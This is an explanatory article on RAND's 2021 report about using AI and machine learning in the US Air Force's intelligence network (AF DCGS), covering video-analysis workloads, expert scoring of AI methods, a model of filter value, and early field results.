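# RAND's 2021 technical report on AI for Air Force intelligence analysis (Menthe et al., Volume 2)

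## The report and the intelligence work it examined

*Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* is a two-volume study of how artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML) could help US Air Force intelligence analysts. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) wrote the study at the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, which published both volumes on 27 January 2021. They studied the Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS), a worldwide network of sites where airmen turn sensor data into intelligence. Their central claim is that AI/ML will not solve the network's problems alone, but can help the network serve commanders better if the Air Force implements the technology properly and pairs it with analysts who have the right skills and training.

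A2, the Air Force's intelligence staff, requested the study from RAND Project AIR FORCE. This division of RAND is the service's federally funded research and development centre, a private body that the government pays for independent analysis of its policy choices. The Air Force therefore paid for a study of its own network. RAND peer-reviews its research reports and states that they do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions.

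According to RAND's description of Volume 1, the team assessed the network's tools and processes, surveyed AI/ML methods, and examined good practice in encouraging innovation and adopting new tools. Volume 1 presents the findings and recommendations in 46 pages. Volume 2 has eleven authors and is 138 pages long in RAND's listing. It contains supporting material for specialists: a fuller account of the method, a primer on the technology, case studies of analytic problems in earlier operations, and best practices for implementing new technology. The account given here of the study's problem, aims and central claim comes from RAND's published summaries of the two volumes.

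Menthe had by then worked on the subject for about a decade. Menthe's RAND publications include a 2012 study of how the Air Force analyses video, a 2013 study of software for the same job and a 2016 study of lessons from past operations. Later, in July 2021, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues published *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, on the use of AI in directing forces. Warren, Menthe and colleagues returned to intelligence in 2025 with *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*. Sense-making here means combining information from several sources into an understanding that supports a decision.

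### From aircraft to report

The Air Force formally classes AF DCGS as a weapon system, the AN/GSQ-272 SENTINEL, although it consists of people, workstations and communications links. Air Combat Command's official fact sheet, *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025), traces it to a unit set up at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in 1992. That unit worked out of 27 deployable shelters, which it took to Saudi Arabia and Guantanamo Bay. Its successors mostly work at fixed sites, such as Langley, Beale in California, Osan in South Korea and Ramstein in Germany, and receive data from aircraft flying near the area of interest. In 2017 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, counted 27 sites, five of them core sites. The U.S. Air Force's shorter fact sheet of the same name lists the U-2 spy plane, the Global Hawk and the Reaper among the aircraft that send them data.

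The intelligence work is easiest to understand through a single video feed from a Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft. The fullest public description of such a feed dates from about 2011, when Menthe and four co-authors visited several sites for *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), another RAND study for the Air Force.

The feed starts with a customer, usually the commander of a ground unit who needs to see a particular place. A launch and recovery crew in the theatre of war gets the aircraft airborne. A pilot and a sensor operator in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, then take control over a satellite link, and the sensor operator points the camera where the customer needs it. The camera has a narrow field of view, which airmen compare to looking through a soda straw. It delivers 30 frames a second, in colour by day and in infrared by day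 or night. This is full-motion video, a term Menthe's team reserved for video of at least 24 frames a second, the rate at which movement looks fluid.

Satellite links and fibre-optic cable carry the pictures to an AF DCGS site. The military calls the work done there processing, exploitation and dissemination. Processing converts the raw data into a form people can use. In exploitation, analysts examine the imagery, video or signals and record what they find. Dissemination delivers the result to whoever needs it. A tasking order assigns each feed to a site in advance, but the sites trade work almost hourly as weather, aircraft maintenance and technical faults disrupt the flying schedule.

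At the larger sites, a crew of three or four typically handled the feed. One imagery analyst kept "eyes on", watching the screen continuously and reporting anything of note. The tactical communicator dealt with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit, mostly by typing in internet chat rooms; an analyst commonly had a dozen open at once. An imagery mission supervisor directed the crew, an imagery report editor prepared the finished products, and a mission operations commander managed the whole operation. Some crews also had a correlation analyst, who looked for opportunities for cross-cueing, which means turning one sensor towards something another sensor has picked up.

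The live exchange with the ground unit was the main product. Written reports came afterwards and mostly recorded that exchange, often with chat text pasted in. The process was sometimes low-tech. On one visit, the researchers watched an analyst hand a report editor a sketch on a sticky note to show which of several screenshots to use.

Intelligence agencies outside the network generally received the reports but not the video. Incident reports deal with events that happened or that someone expected to happen, so an analyst who wanted to learn from the absence of events, such as a month without traffic on a road, had little to search. Menthe's team therefore wanted the Air Force to keep all its video in one searchable database, and noted that television studios with very small budgets already did this.

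In 2011 the Air Force still assigned crews by aircraft. Air Combat Command now describes, in a fact sheet, specialised Analysis and Exploitation Teams that tailor their work to the questions air commanders rank highest, and it calls AF DCGS the service's "primary sense-making weapon system". The fact sheet is only weak evidence of how crews work in practice, but it shows that the Air Force intends to move from watching feeds towards answering questions.

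### More video than people to watch it

Menthe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that intelligence collection and demand had grown for two decades while the time for getting intelligence to its users had shrunk. Analysts had to exploit everything the sensors collected, which kept many of them on routine tasks, and their tools and databases did not give them easy access to the information they needed. As a result, they wrote, analysts were not doing the larger strategic analyses that the Air Force needed for the threats in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon document that put competition with China and Russia ahead of counterterrorism.

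The duty to exploit everything is probably the most damaging of these strands, because it ties the number of analysts to the quantity of data, regardless of their value. Figures from the 2012 study, though now dated, illustrate this. Air Force planners then measured demand in combat air patrols, each of which kept a region under surveillance 24 hours a day with several aircraft in rotation. One Predator or Reaper patrol could involve up to 192 airmen: 49 in the element that flew the mission, 59 who launched, recovered and maintained the aircraft, and 84 who handled the intelligence. Thirty of the 84 only analysed video from one camera, a number that allows for shifts, leave and illness. Patrols that shared a base could share some staff, so the real totals were lower. Even so, the Air Force estimated that about 4,750 people were handling intelligence from remotely piloted aircraft in fiscal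 year 2011. Sensors over Iraq and Afghanistan were collecting more than 10,000 hours of video a month, and the service's target was rising from 50 patrols to 65.

New sensors threatened to make this arrangement unworkable. Gorgon Stare, a wide-area camera system for the Reaper, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second and could send out ten or more sub-views, each about as large as an ordinary camera's picture. A planned successor could supply 65. Menthe's team estimated that the Air Force, which had fewer than 60 such pictures to watch at the time, might have nearly 4,000 by 2015. They calculated that 3,900 pictures, at 30 analysts each, would require 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

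They rightly called this a fictitious "scare number". Nobody proposed to hire 117,000 analysts. The smaller crews that sites actually used would have cut the total by about half, and the calculation assumes that every sub-view needs as much attention as a camera a commander has requested. The figure is a projection from 2011 and should not be used as an estimate of the 2021 workload. It does show that the Air Force could not keep assigning one crew to each picture with the new sensors, however much it trimmed the crews.

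The remedies in the 2012 study were mostly organisational. Its authors looked at two civilian trades that watch a great deal of video, closed-circuit television surveillance and the production of reality television, and drew four recommendations from them:

- Seat analysts in a control room facing a shared display of all the relevant video.
- Build a single database for video and still images.
- Standardise the language of the chat rooms, give analysts headsets that turn speech into text, and move towards one point of contact for each supported unit.
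- Assign crews to an area instead of an aircraft, with a pool of other analysts behind them for slower work and for sudden surges.

The area crew's supervisor would also decide which video someone must watch live and which could wait. This would in effect end the duty to watch everything live, but in 2021 Menthe and colleagues still listed the need to exploit all collections among the network's problems.

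The 2012 report also saw promise in automatic target recognition, software that could monitor the screens and alert a human when something of interest appeared. It described the software as not yet ready, and added that new technology could not determine how much analysis a given piece of video required. The central claim of the 2021 report clearly builds on that point. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard et al., 2013) went further on software, recommending systems that direct analysts' attention to the significant frames.

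Air Force leaders had known about the problem for years. In January 2013, senior officers, enlisted members and civilians met and made "Revolutionize Analysis and Exploitation" one of five priorities, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Revolutionizing AF Intelligence Analysis* (2014). In September 2015, Lt. Gen. Robert Otto told a conference that the service had to find a way to embrace machine learning and data tagging because more information was reaching AF DCGS than ever before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sifting Through The Data Stacks*.

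Part of the difficulty came from the network's earlier success. In *Rethinking the Information Paradigm*, Kemp (2018), a retired Air Force colonel, credits the network's record in the wars after 2001 to continuous innovation and "sheer mass", as the enterprise grew on an industrial scale to meet urgent needs. Kemp was writing about the move to contested environments, where an opponent can threaten the aircraft and their data links. According to the preface to RAND's 2016 study, irregular warfare had been the military's main focus since September 2001, and the Air Force's intelligence chief wanted analysts to be able to support a broader range of operations. A workforce built around live video for ground patrols would not develop the habits of strategic analysis just because the strategy had changed.

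Evidence from outside RAND supports the complaint about poor tools. An Air Force test squadron finished evaluating version 4.1 of the network's software for geospatial intelligence (imagery and other location data) in July 2017, and DOT&E reported that it "did not significantly improve" the service's capabilities. DOT&E also judged another release, SR 3.0.1, operationally unsuitable and unable to survive cyber threats. Neither finding concerns AI, but they are a warning that an upgrade can change very little on the operations floor.

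### Four aims, and a conflict between two of them

Menthe and colleagues examined technologies that could make AF DCGS more effective, more efficient, better at using human capital, and more agile. For the video crew, effectiveness means catching the important event and telling the ground unit in time. Efficiency is how much of this work the network does with a given number of people and hours. Using human capital well means giving trained analysts tasks that need their training, and agility means being able to shift people and attention when a mission changes, as the pool of analysts in the 2012 proposal would have allowed.

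These aims can conflict, and the 2012 study contains a clear example. Security firms save labour by having each guard monitor several screens, while an Air Force analyst watches only one. Menthe's team asked what would happen if the Air Force copied the firms, and found the best evidence in experiments from the early 1970s, which followed a series of escapes from British maximum-security prisons. Researchers showed observers staged footage of prison life and asked them to press a button whenever they saw a suspicious incident, such as a prisoner paying undue attention to an exterior wall.

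Observers with a single screen caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 per cent and raised more false alarms, and with sixteen they caught 64 per cent at best. Moving from one screen to four requires only a quarter as many observers but misses about one incident in six. That loss may be acceptable in a shopping centre but not for a patrol under fire. Menthe's team concluded that, "mind-numbing though the practice may seem", the Air Force should keep one person watching each screen for any video that needs live monitoring.

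The experiments are old, and fixed prison cameras differ from a moving aircraft's view of unfamiliar ground, so the percentages will not transfer exactly. In the same research, performance also fell when observers watched for a second hour, from 71 to 62 per cent in one test, but cutting the session to half an hour brought no measurable gain. Analysts' attention therefore declines during a shift, and supervisors have to ration it.

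Software that monitors some of the screens would ease the conflict. Menthe's team expected computer vision, which finds or identifies objects in images and video, to do this first where time was less critical. Its value would depend on how often it missed things and how quickly it issued alerts. In 2012, they wrote, nobody yet fully understood how fast and accurate it needed to be.

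## How the team surveyed technologies and related them to analysts' tasks

RAND's summaries only outline how Menthe and colleagues assessed existing tools and surveyed AI/ML methods. They include no rating scale, ratings of individual technologies or rule for matching technologies to tasks. Two other RAND studies from the same period are more explicit. One estimated how soon the Defense Department could use different kinds of AI at scale. The other, the July 2021 study of command and control (the work of directing forces), scored how well particular AI systems fit particular problems. Menthe and Edward Geist worked on both that study and the intelligence study, but that doesn't mean the intelligence team used the same scoring method.

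Starting with tools and processes can help show which uses of AI/ML matter more to analysts. A survey of methods alone would not show whether they would benefit more from software that monitors video, which would ease the duty to exploit everything, or from better search, which would ease their trouble in reaching information. Walsh and colleagues similarly argue that in command and control, an accurate, efficient algorithm has no military use if it addresses the wrong problem. They also cite Volume 1 of the intelligence study to support the view that better data may improve results more than a smarter algorithm.

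### How ready the technology was around 2020

Congress and the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's coordinating office for AI, asked RAND how well placed the Defense Department was to use the technology. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the assessment they made in 2019. They placed military uses of AI on a spectrum according to four factors: how far the user controls the operating environment, how ample the resources are, how fast events move, and how much harm a failure would do. They then estimated how long sustained investment would take to produce use at scale, counting from 2019:

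- Up to five years for enterprise AI, such as managing health records at military hospitals.
- Five to ten years for most mission-support AI, such as Project Maven, which uses machine learning to help people analyse drone video.
- More than ten years for most operational AI, which works inside weapon systems against an active enemy.

Exploitation of full-motion video falls under mission support, so its estimate runs from 2024 to 2029. Use at scale is a harder test of maturity than a successful demonstration. According to Breaking Defense, an adviser at the Air Force Research Laboratory said in March 2021 that the service had no general way to spread its early successes with AI and needed to move "away from these single point demos to true scalability".

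Tarraf and colleagues offered their time periods as a rule of thumb and expected some applications to progress faster. They sorted AI by its use and did not rate language tools or automation separately. The same software could therefore fall into two groups. For example, a program that recognises vehicles is mission-support AI at a ground site but operational AI in a missile.

### Computer vision, language tools and automation

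Computer vision most closely matches the job of the analyst who keeps "eyes on" the screen. Developers usually build an object detector by training a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable values. They train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn and labelled a box around each object. The network proposes boxes and labels for an image, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the values to reduce it, repeating this cycle many times. In use, the detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system alerts an analyst when a score passes a threshold that the operators choose.

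A lower threshold catches more real events but raises more false alarms. At 30 frames a second, an hour of video contains 108,000 frames, so a detector that raised a false alarm on one frame in 10,000 would interrupt the analyst about eleven times an hour. For this reason, designers often require an object to persist over several frames before the system sends an alert.

A 2023 thesis by Maj. Nicholas Bauman proposes using computer vision to handle the glut of Reaper video, according to Air University's summary. Tarraf and colleagues explained why this was not yet easy. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, needed large data sets. Its algorithms were highly specific to the applications they were designed for, and most demonstrated applications were commercial. A detector trained on street scenes, for example, might not recognise a truck from above in infrared.

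Developers have since eased the shortage of labelled data by training models on images and text together. An analyst can now describe an object in words and have the software look for it, without waiting for engineers to train a detector on that object. The Air Force would still have to measure misses and false alarms on its own video, since how serious each error is depends on the mission.

Natural language processing suits work with text and speech, such as following the dozen chat rooms that a tactical communicator kept open or searching the archive of written reports. Around 2020 an agency typically needed separate programs to translate, pick out names and places, and summarise, but a large language model can now do all three. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question from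 an archive, a search program converts each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the reports closest to the question, and passes them to the model, which drafts an answer. An analyst could ask which nights had no traffic on a road, provided that someone had recorded those nights.

Searching reports at a fixed site lies near the enterprise end of the spectrum by the four factors of the 2019 assessment, since computing power is ample and the analyst can check a doubtful summary against the original. This position would imply use at scale by about 2024. The technology was ready roughly on time, but permission to use it lagged. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from SCSP, an American organisation that promotes national competitiveness in technology, describes managers who banned generative AI or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents,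 which models already did well. SCSP attributes this partly to doubts that the software added much to the work of highly trained experts. It criticised the view that AI was "just another software tool" and expected future models to transform intelligence analysis.

Analytic automation covers the routine steps between a detection and a report. The simplest kind follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. For example, when a vehicle enters a marked area, the software records the time and place, saves the frame, checks a database for earlier sightings and posts an alert. Much of the work in a military headquarters may need only this kind of automation. Walsh and colleagues examined over 700 technical requirements for the Air Operations Center, where the Air Force plans and directs air campaigns. They judged that 44 per cent involved changing information, such as turning a commander's guidance into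 a plan, and so were more likely to need AI. The rest involved only storing information or passing it on.

Rule-based software was mature long before 2020, but connecting it to older systems was difficult. The Air Operations Center ran on more than 50 technologies and applications, with proprietary interfaces that changed often. Trouble integrating them contributed to the cancellation of a major upgrade in 2016. Automation in AF DCGS, a different system, also depends on whether the chat rooms, databases and video players can exchange data.

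Language models have since extended automation to steps that designers cannot write down as rules. Developers now run them as agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions using databases and other software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence and machine learning for command and control* (2025) describes a project with ten technical areas, including generative AI and the command and control of AI systems. The project invites companies to propose new methods, so it is better evidence of what the Air Force wants than of what already works. Agents are harder to test than fixed rules because they may take different steps toward the same goal each time.

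### Scoring the fit between a problem and a technology

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked for the command-and-control study in 2019 because it needed a way to tell which AI systems suited which problems. Walsh and colleagues described each problem by ten characteristics and each AI system by eight capabilities, then asked experts which capabilities mattered for which characteristics.

Two of the ten characteristics concern time: how fast people must plan and act (operational tempo) and how quickly conditions change. Two concern complexity: the size of the problem and how hard it is to divide into independent parts. Five concern information: scarce data, clutter or noise, unpredictable results of actions, unclear goals, and incomplete knowledge. The last is what people stand to gain or lose. The team rated each characteristic from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent) and defined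 every step. For operational tempo, 0 meant that people had weeks or longer to respond, 2 meant hours, and 4 meant seconds.

For each of ten military processes, Walsh and colleagues interviewed a serving or retired officer with at least two years' experience of it. They rated ten games and test environments themselves. On average, the games had 30 per cent of the characteristics and the military processes had 93 per cent. Success at chess or Go was therefore weak evidence that an AI system could help a headquarters.

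The eight capabilities also received ratings from 0 to 4:

- Computational efficiency: how the time and memory required grow with the size of the problem.
- Data efficiency: how little training data the system needs.
- Soundness: whether it returns only valid answers.
- Optimality: how close its answers come to the best possible.
- Robustness: whether it behaves sensibly in unexpected conditions.
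- Learning: whether it improves with training or experience.
- Explainability: whether an expert can understand why it gave an answer.
- Assuredness: whether an expert can establish that it works as intended.

An online panel of 49 AI experts, mostly from government laboratories and federally funded research centres, linked the two lists. They rated how important each capability was for each characteristic, 80 pairs in all, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then saw one another's ratings and reasons, discussed them, and could revise their answers in a final round. The panel judged 36 pairs extremely important. Robustness mattered for nine of the ten characteristics, more than any other capability.

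The suitability score uses only those 36 pairs. For each pair, the team multiplied the problem's rating on the characteristic by the system's rating on the capability, then added up the products.

One of the study's cases is the master air attack plan, the daily schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. Teams of planners produce it largely by hand over 24 hours. Walsh and colleagues compared two programs for the job. An optimiser (a mixed-integer program) searches for the most valuable schedule within limits on aircraft, fuel and time. A priority rule (a greedy heuristic) schedules missions in order of importance until the aircraft run out. In the table, a capability's weight is the sum of the plan's ratings on all the characteristics for which the panel considered that capability extremely important. For example, the plan's ratings of 2 each for tempo, rate of change and complexity give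 computational efficiency a weight of 6.

| Capability | Weight | Optimiser: rating | Optimiser: points | Priority rule: rating | Priority rule: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Data efficiency | 9 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Soundness | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Optimality | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness | 16 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| Learning | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
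| Explainability | 8 | 3 | 24 | 4 | 32 |
| Assuredness | 13 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 52 |
| Total | | | 176 | | 199 |

The priority rule wins by 23 points. It gains 24 for speed and 8 for being easier to explain, and loses 9 because its schedules are less valuable.

The team then ran both programs on a test problem with 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft and four tankers. The priority rule came within 17 per cent of the best possible value in two seconds. The optimiser overtook it after ten minutes and came within 2 per cent after ten hours. Walsh and colleagues therefore favoured a hybrid, in which the priority rule produces a first schedule and the optimiser improves it while time allows. The hybrid scored 200, only one point more than the priority rule alone. The timings support the hybrid much more strongly than its score does, although the reported tests cover only the two separate programs.

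*Beyond Targeting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the same planning cycle. CSET argues that AI decision support could make the cycle faster and less labour-intensive while preserving human judgment, and could let the Air Force revisit its decades-old 72-hour timeline.

Walsh and colleagues did not score the exploitation of video, but the panel's judgments suggest which capabilities would matter most. Live alerting for a patrol is fast, the picture is cluttered, and mistakes are dangerous. The panel considered robustness and assuredness extremely important for all three characteristics. The four learning systems in the study averaged only 0.8 for robustness and 0 for assuredness, against 2 and 3.3 for the six systems that do not learn. Searching last month's video is slower and mistakes usually do less harm, so a trained detector should suit that task better.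 This fits the expectation in Menthe's 2012 study that computer vision would be useful first where time was less critical.

### How far to trust expert ratings

The main advantage of this method is that it takes little work. Once the panel has done its part, ten ratings for each of ten problems and eight for each of ten AI systems, 180 in all, are enough to compare 100 combinations. Testing a single combination can mean building a model of the problem and running it for hours, so ratings are a sensible way to discard poor candidates before testing.

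The ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Only one officer rated each military process, so the team could not check whether a second officer would have agreed. Most of the panel worked in military settings, and Walsh and colleagues warn that the results apply best to such settings. The number of pairs on which the experts disagreed fell from eight to three between the first and last rounds, but the number of participants also fell, from 49 to 25. Some of the apparent consensus may therefore reflect who stayed. Experts could also disagree for substantive reasons. Some thought explanations were vital in fast operations because people must trust the output quickly, while others thought they were of little use because nobody would have time to read them.

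Small choices in the ratings can also change the margin between two methods. On the study's scale for computational efficiency, a program scores 0 if its running time grows exponentially, 1 if it grows polynomially and 2 if it grows linearly. Walsh and colleagues gave the optimiser 0 while describing its growth as polynomial, and gave the priority rule 4 while describing its growth as linear or less. Ratings of 1 and 2 would change the totals to 182 and 187, cutting the priority rule's lead from 23 points to 5. The priority rule would still rank higher, but by a much less convincing margin.

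The study's technology ratings are also dated, because its ten AI systems include no large language model, the kind of software that has changed most since the study was published. The ratings of military problems should last longer, because new AI models do not change, for example, how quickly a rescue mission must launch. An organisation reusing the method could keep many of the problem ratings and rate the new systems.

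A suitability score does not measure performance. In the study's chess example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself through self-play, scored 33, while an older search method called alpha-beta pruning scored 85, although AlphaZero is the stronger player. The older method scored higher largely because it is easier to explain and verify. Those qualities matter in a headquarters, but a user who relied on the scores to choose a program for winning at chess would choose the weaker one.

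Other researchers have combined expert judgment with different kinds of evidence. In 2021, a team at the US Army War College was asked how technology could help Army intelligence analysts in the 2030s. The team used interviews and group ranking alongside case studies, statistical analysis and prediction markets. Combining these methods reduces dependence on a single panel, but forecasts of the 2030s cannot replace testing a working tool.

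Tests are biased towards capabilities that are easy to measure. Walsh and colleagues classified 241 measures from 30 programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. About half of the programmes measured soundness or optimality, the two capabilities that the expert panel ranked lowest. Only a third measured robustness, which the panel ranked first.

An experiment in the same study illustrates what testing only in good conditions can miss. The team used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which a learning program had to position an aircraft so that its sensor could identify two moving ground units. With a perfect sensor, the program approached the maximum score after about 50 hours of training. With a sensor that became unreliable at a distance, it had still not learned to observe both units after 200 hours. It learned to do so when the team added a second program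 that calculated where the sensor would gain the most information.

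## What past operations, a model and field use show about such tools

The 2021 report's central claim concerns what happens when working analysts use the software, so expert ratings and laboratory tests cannot settle it. In their public summary of Volume 2, Menthe and colleagues give no details of its case studies or best practices. An earlier RAND study, which three of Volume 2's eleven authors also worked on, gives a fuller account of past operations.

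### Failures in earlier operations

In *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence*, Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues (2016) drew nine lessons from hundreds of observations in official lessons-learned reports, other literature, interviews and a survey. They kept only themes that recurred in independent sources, but lacked the resources to verify the evidence behind each lesson. Much of that evidence is testimony, and only 54 of 250 people answered the survey.

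During the 2011 air campaign over Libya, the mission changed rapidly from evacuating noncombatants to enforcing a no-fly zone, then to protecting civilians. Maj. Gen. Margaret Woodward, who commanded the air component, later called the operation a great success but warned that in some respects it should serve as a wake-up call. Intelligence agencies had not prepared enough information about targets. Approval to use surveillance aircraft, including those with full-motion video, came too late, and communication barriers hindered sharing between American and other NATO forces.

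Analysts in this case had too little current information, unlike the video crews, who had too much. They also lacked background knowledge. Alkire and colleagues divided analysis into process (methods of reasoning, such as critical thinking) and context (knowledge of the problem and its setting). Analysts could use the same methods in a different kind of war, but they needed new context. Many who had spent a decade on irregular warfare knew little about conventional operations.

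Software might have helped in Libya by searching old reports or moving data between incompatible systems. It could not have authorized the release of an aircraft or supplied target intelligence that nobody had collected. Alkire and colleagues concluded that tools could complement knowledge but not replace it where it was missing.

Responsibilities were also unclear during combat operations in air, space and cyberspace. Some analysts discovered afterwards that they had duplicated other people's work. Others had to answer questions beyond their training, or did not know whom to call for help. Interviewees blamed staff shortages, the long focus on irregular warfare and a lack of exercises. Because these are failures of organisation and training, a shared display of who is working on what would reduce duplication only after a commander has decided who is responsible for what.

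Alkire and colleagues saw implications for software in seven of the nine lessons. The other two were about unclear responsibilities and the difficulty of building expertise during a military career. Interviewees raised the second more often than anything else. Officers changed jobs too often to master a subject, and the Air Force moved senior enlisted analysts from analysis into management. These examples support the view that software alone is not enough. They can't be used to estimate what share of failures better software could prevent, because the team set out to look for problems with skills and careers as well as tools.

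The study also contains the best argument for automation, which is that Alkire and colleagues considered some kind of it unavoidable as the volume of data grew. They recommended that software tag and store all data on arrival, and that analysts retrieve what they need when a question arises. This would save labour only if commanders accepted that much of the video would go unwatched. Television producers, whom the team consulted about handling large amounts of footage, could not imagine shooting material that nobody might watch, and one executive asked who would pay for it.

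### What a filter is worth

If analysts can read only part of what arrives, software that chooses the part could be very valuable. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, worked out how to measure that value. They first sorted AI by how people use its output, which gave four roles:

- Evaluation support helps managers judge the intelligence process, for example by showing which national priorities receive too few reports.
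- Automated analysis transforms data or draws conclusions without human supervision, for example by transcribing, translating and summarising intercepted speech.
- Information prioritisation directs analysts to the items most worth their time.
- Collection support directs sensors, for example by using an intercepted signal to point a camera.

One product can fill several roles. Ish and colleagues discuss an imaginary digital assistant that gives an analyst historical statistics on no-confidence votes, alerts her to a new report and shows her that her accuracy has fallen to 47 per cent. An agency would have to evaluate each function separately.

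Ideally, an agency would measure any such tool by its effect on national security. That would require knowing how events would have unfolded if policymakers had acted differently, so Ish and colleagues looked only at the tool's effect on the next step in the intelligence process. This approach works well for information prioritisation and collection support, because both allocate an analyst's or a sensor's time, which can be measured. For evaluation support and automated analysis, they could suggest minimum standards but no general way to measure the benefit.

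Their mathematical model covers information prioritisation. A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive, a useless item that it flags, wastes reading time. A false negative, a useful item that it fails to flag, may leave a gap in an assessment, and nobody can put a defensible price on that. Ish and colleagues therefore avoided pricing misses and instead calculated how many useful items an analyst finds in a given amount of reading. The analyst reads flagged items first, in random order, and turns to the others only if time remains. Until the flagged items run out:

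useful items found = items read × (useful items flagged ÷ all items flagged)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 items arrive, 100 of them are useful, and an analyst has time to read 500. Reading at random, the analyst would find about 5 useful items. A broad filter that catches 80 per cent of the useful items and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 80 useful items and 495 useless ones, 575 in all. If the analyst read 500 of these at random, they would find about 70 useful items (500 × 80 ÷ 575). About 10 useful items would remain unread among those flagged, and the filter would miss the other 20.

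A narrow filter might catch 50 per cent of the useful items but wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the rest. Accuracy in the table means the share of all 10,000 items that a filter labels correctly.

| | No filter | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful items flagged | – | 80 | 50 |
| Useless items flagged | – | 495 | 99 |
| Accuracy | – | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Useful items found by reading 100 | 1 | 14 | 34 |
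| Useful items found by reading 500 | 5 | 70 | 52 |

The narrow filter is more accurate and is better for an analyst who can read 100 items, but the broad filter is better for one who can read 500. Accuracy is misleading here because useless items vastly outnumber useful ones. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate but would find nothing useful. In a similar example from Ish and colleagues, ten of 10,000 images are useful and an analyst can view 100. A system with 98 per cent accuracy leads the analyst to three useful images, while one with 99 per cent accuracy leads to only one.

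The best setting also depends on staffing. Under most conditions, operators should set the threshold so that the filter flags exactly as many items as analysts can read. If a unit loses staff or gains duties, someone has to adjust the filter. Managers can also use the model to decide how much analyst time to devote to reading. With Ish and colleagues' demonstration filter, reading 20 per cent of the items found roughly 90 per cent of the useful ones, but finding nearly all of them required about twice as much reading.

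This supports the implementation part of the central claim well, since the same software can be worth more or less depending on how a unit uses it. The model has little bearing on training. It treats every useful item as equally valuable, assumes that each takes the same time to read, and assumes that the analyst cannot guess from a title or a glance which item to open. It also suits items that arrive in batches better than live alerts, which analysts must deal with one at a time. An agency could not use the model to decide whether to buy a filter or hire another linguist.

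### Results from the Air Force's own network

The Air Force had installed AI in AF DCGS before RAND published its 2021 report. Welsh's Air Force news article, *Using AI to improve intelligence gathering*, describes real time analytics, a platform on which engineers can run and replace algorithms from different suppliers. The project team began with a three-month study in August 2016, showed operators sample technology that November and received funding in March 2017. It installed version 1.1 in October 2019, and the Air Force announced in February 2020 that the system was ready for initial operational use.

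Users chose full-motion video as the first application, and the team reviewed their requests every three months. This is sensible practice, and it shows that the service could give its analysts machine learning tools. Welsh gives no figures for missed objects, false alarms or time saved, so we can't tell how much the system helped them.

Air Force Research Laboratory adviser Jean-Charles Ledé said in March 2021 that an AI system in AF DCGS had increased analysts' "data production" tenfold, according to Breaking Defense's *Some ‘Quick Wins,’ But Air Force Struggles With AI*. He said one cell of analysts had produced more in three months than the rest of the Air Force had in a year. Ledé also complained that the service could not spread its early successes.

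A gain of that size would matter even if Ledé exaggerated it considerably. But it is a gain in output, which does not necessarily give commanders the answers they need. Ish and colleagues cite a warning by the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal that faster processing may move the bottleneck to the experienced people who must interpret the results. Ten times as many vehicle records would help a commander only if someone could work out which vehicles mattered. The figures also come from one cell, and Ledé did not say how its missions or staffing compared with those of other units.

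By 2025, RAND's advice had become more specific. Warren and colleagues studied how the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, could use AI for sense-making, particularly to find and track targets. They stressed carefully prepared data, labeled with what each item contains and where it came from. Analysts who know the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its failures. For example, if they know a detector learned mainly from images of deserts, they would check its results more closely over a snowy forest.

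Warren and colleagues also saw a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by specialists. Such rules may be particularly useful for rare equipment, for which there are few training examples.

They recommend that the Air Force choose fewer new tools, because analysts were tired of them, and favour those that fit existing workflows and need little training support. It should also plan for analysts losing skills they no longer practise, perhaps by building data sets to train analysts in them. The advice on workflows conflicts somewhat with the 2016 proposal to stop examining everything on arrival, which would change the daily routine of every video crew. Warren and colleagues propose that the Air Force adopt less disruptive AI early, to prepare for the more disruptive kinds it will need later. That seems reasonable, although a service that only buys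 tools to fit its current routine could automate work it ought to drop.

Research on how people respond to software supports the concern about implementation. Alkire and colleagues noted that people judge a machine's failures more harshly than a colleague's, and that seeing or even hearing about one failure makes them less likely to trust the system again. Hood (2023), in a research monograph for the National Intelligence University, identified two further influences on decisions made with AI: whether users consider themselves experts on the subject, and how the software presents its recommendations. The same algorithm could therefore lead to different decisions if the users or the presentation changed.

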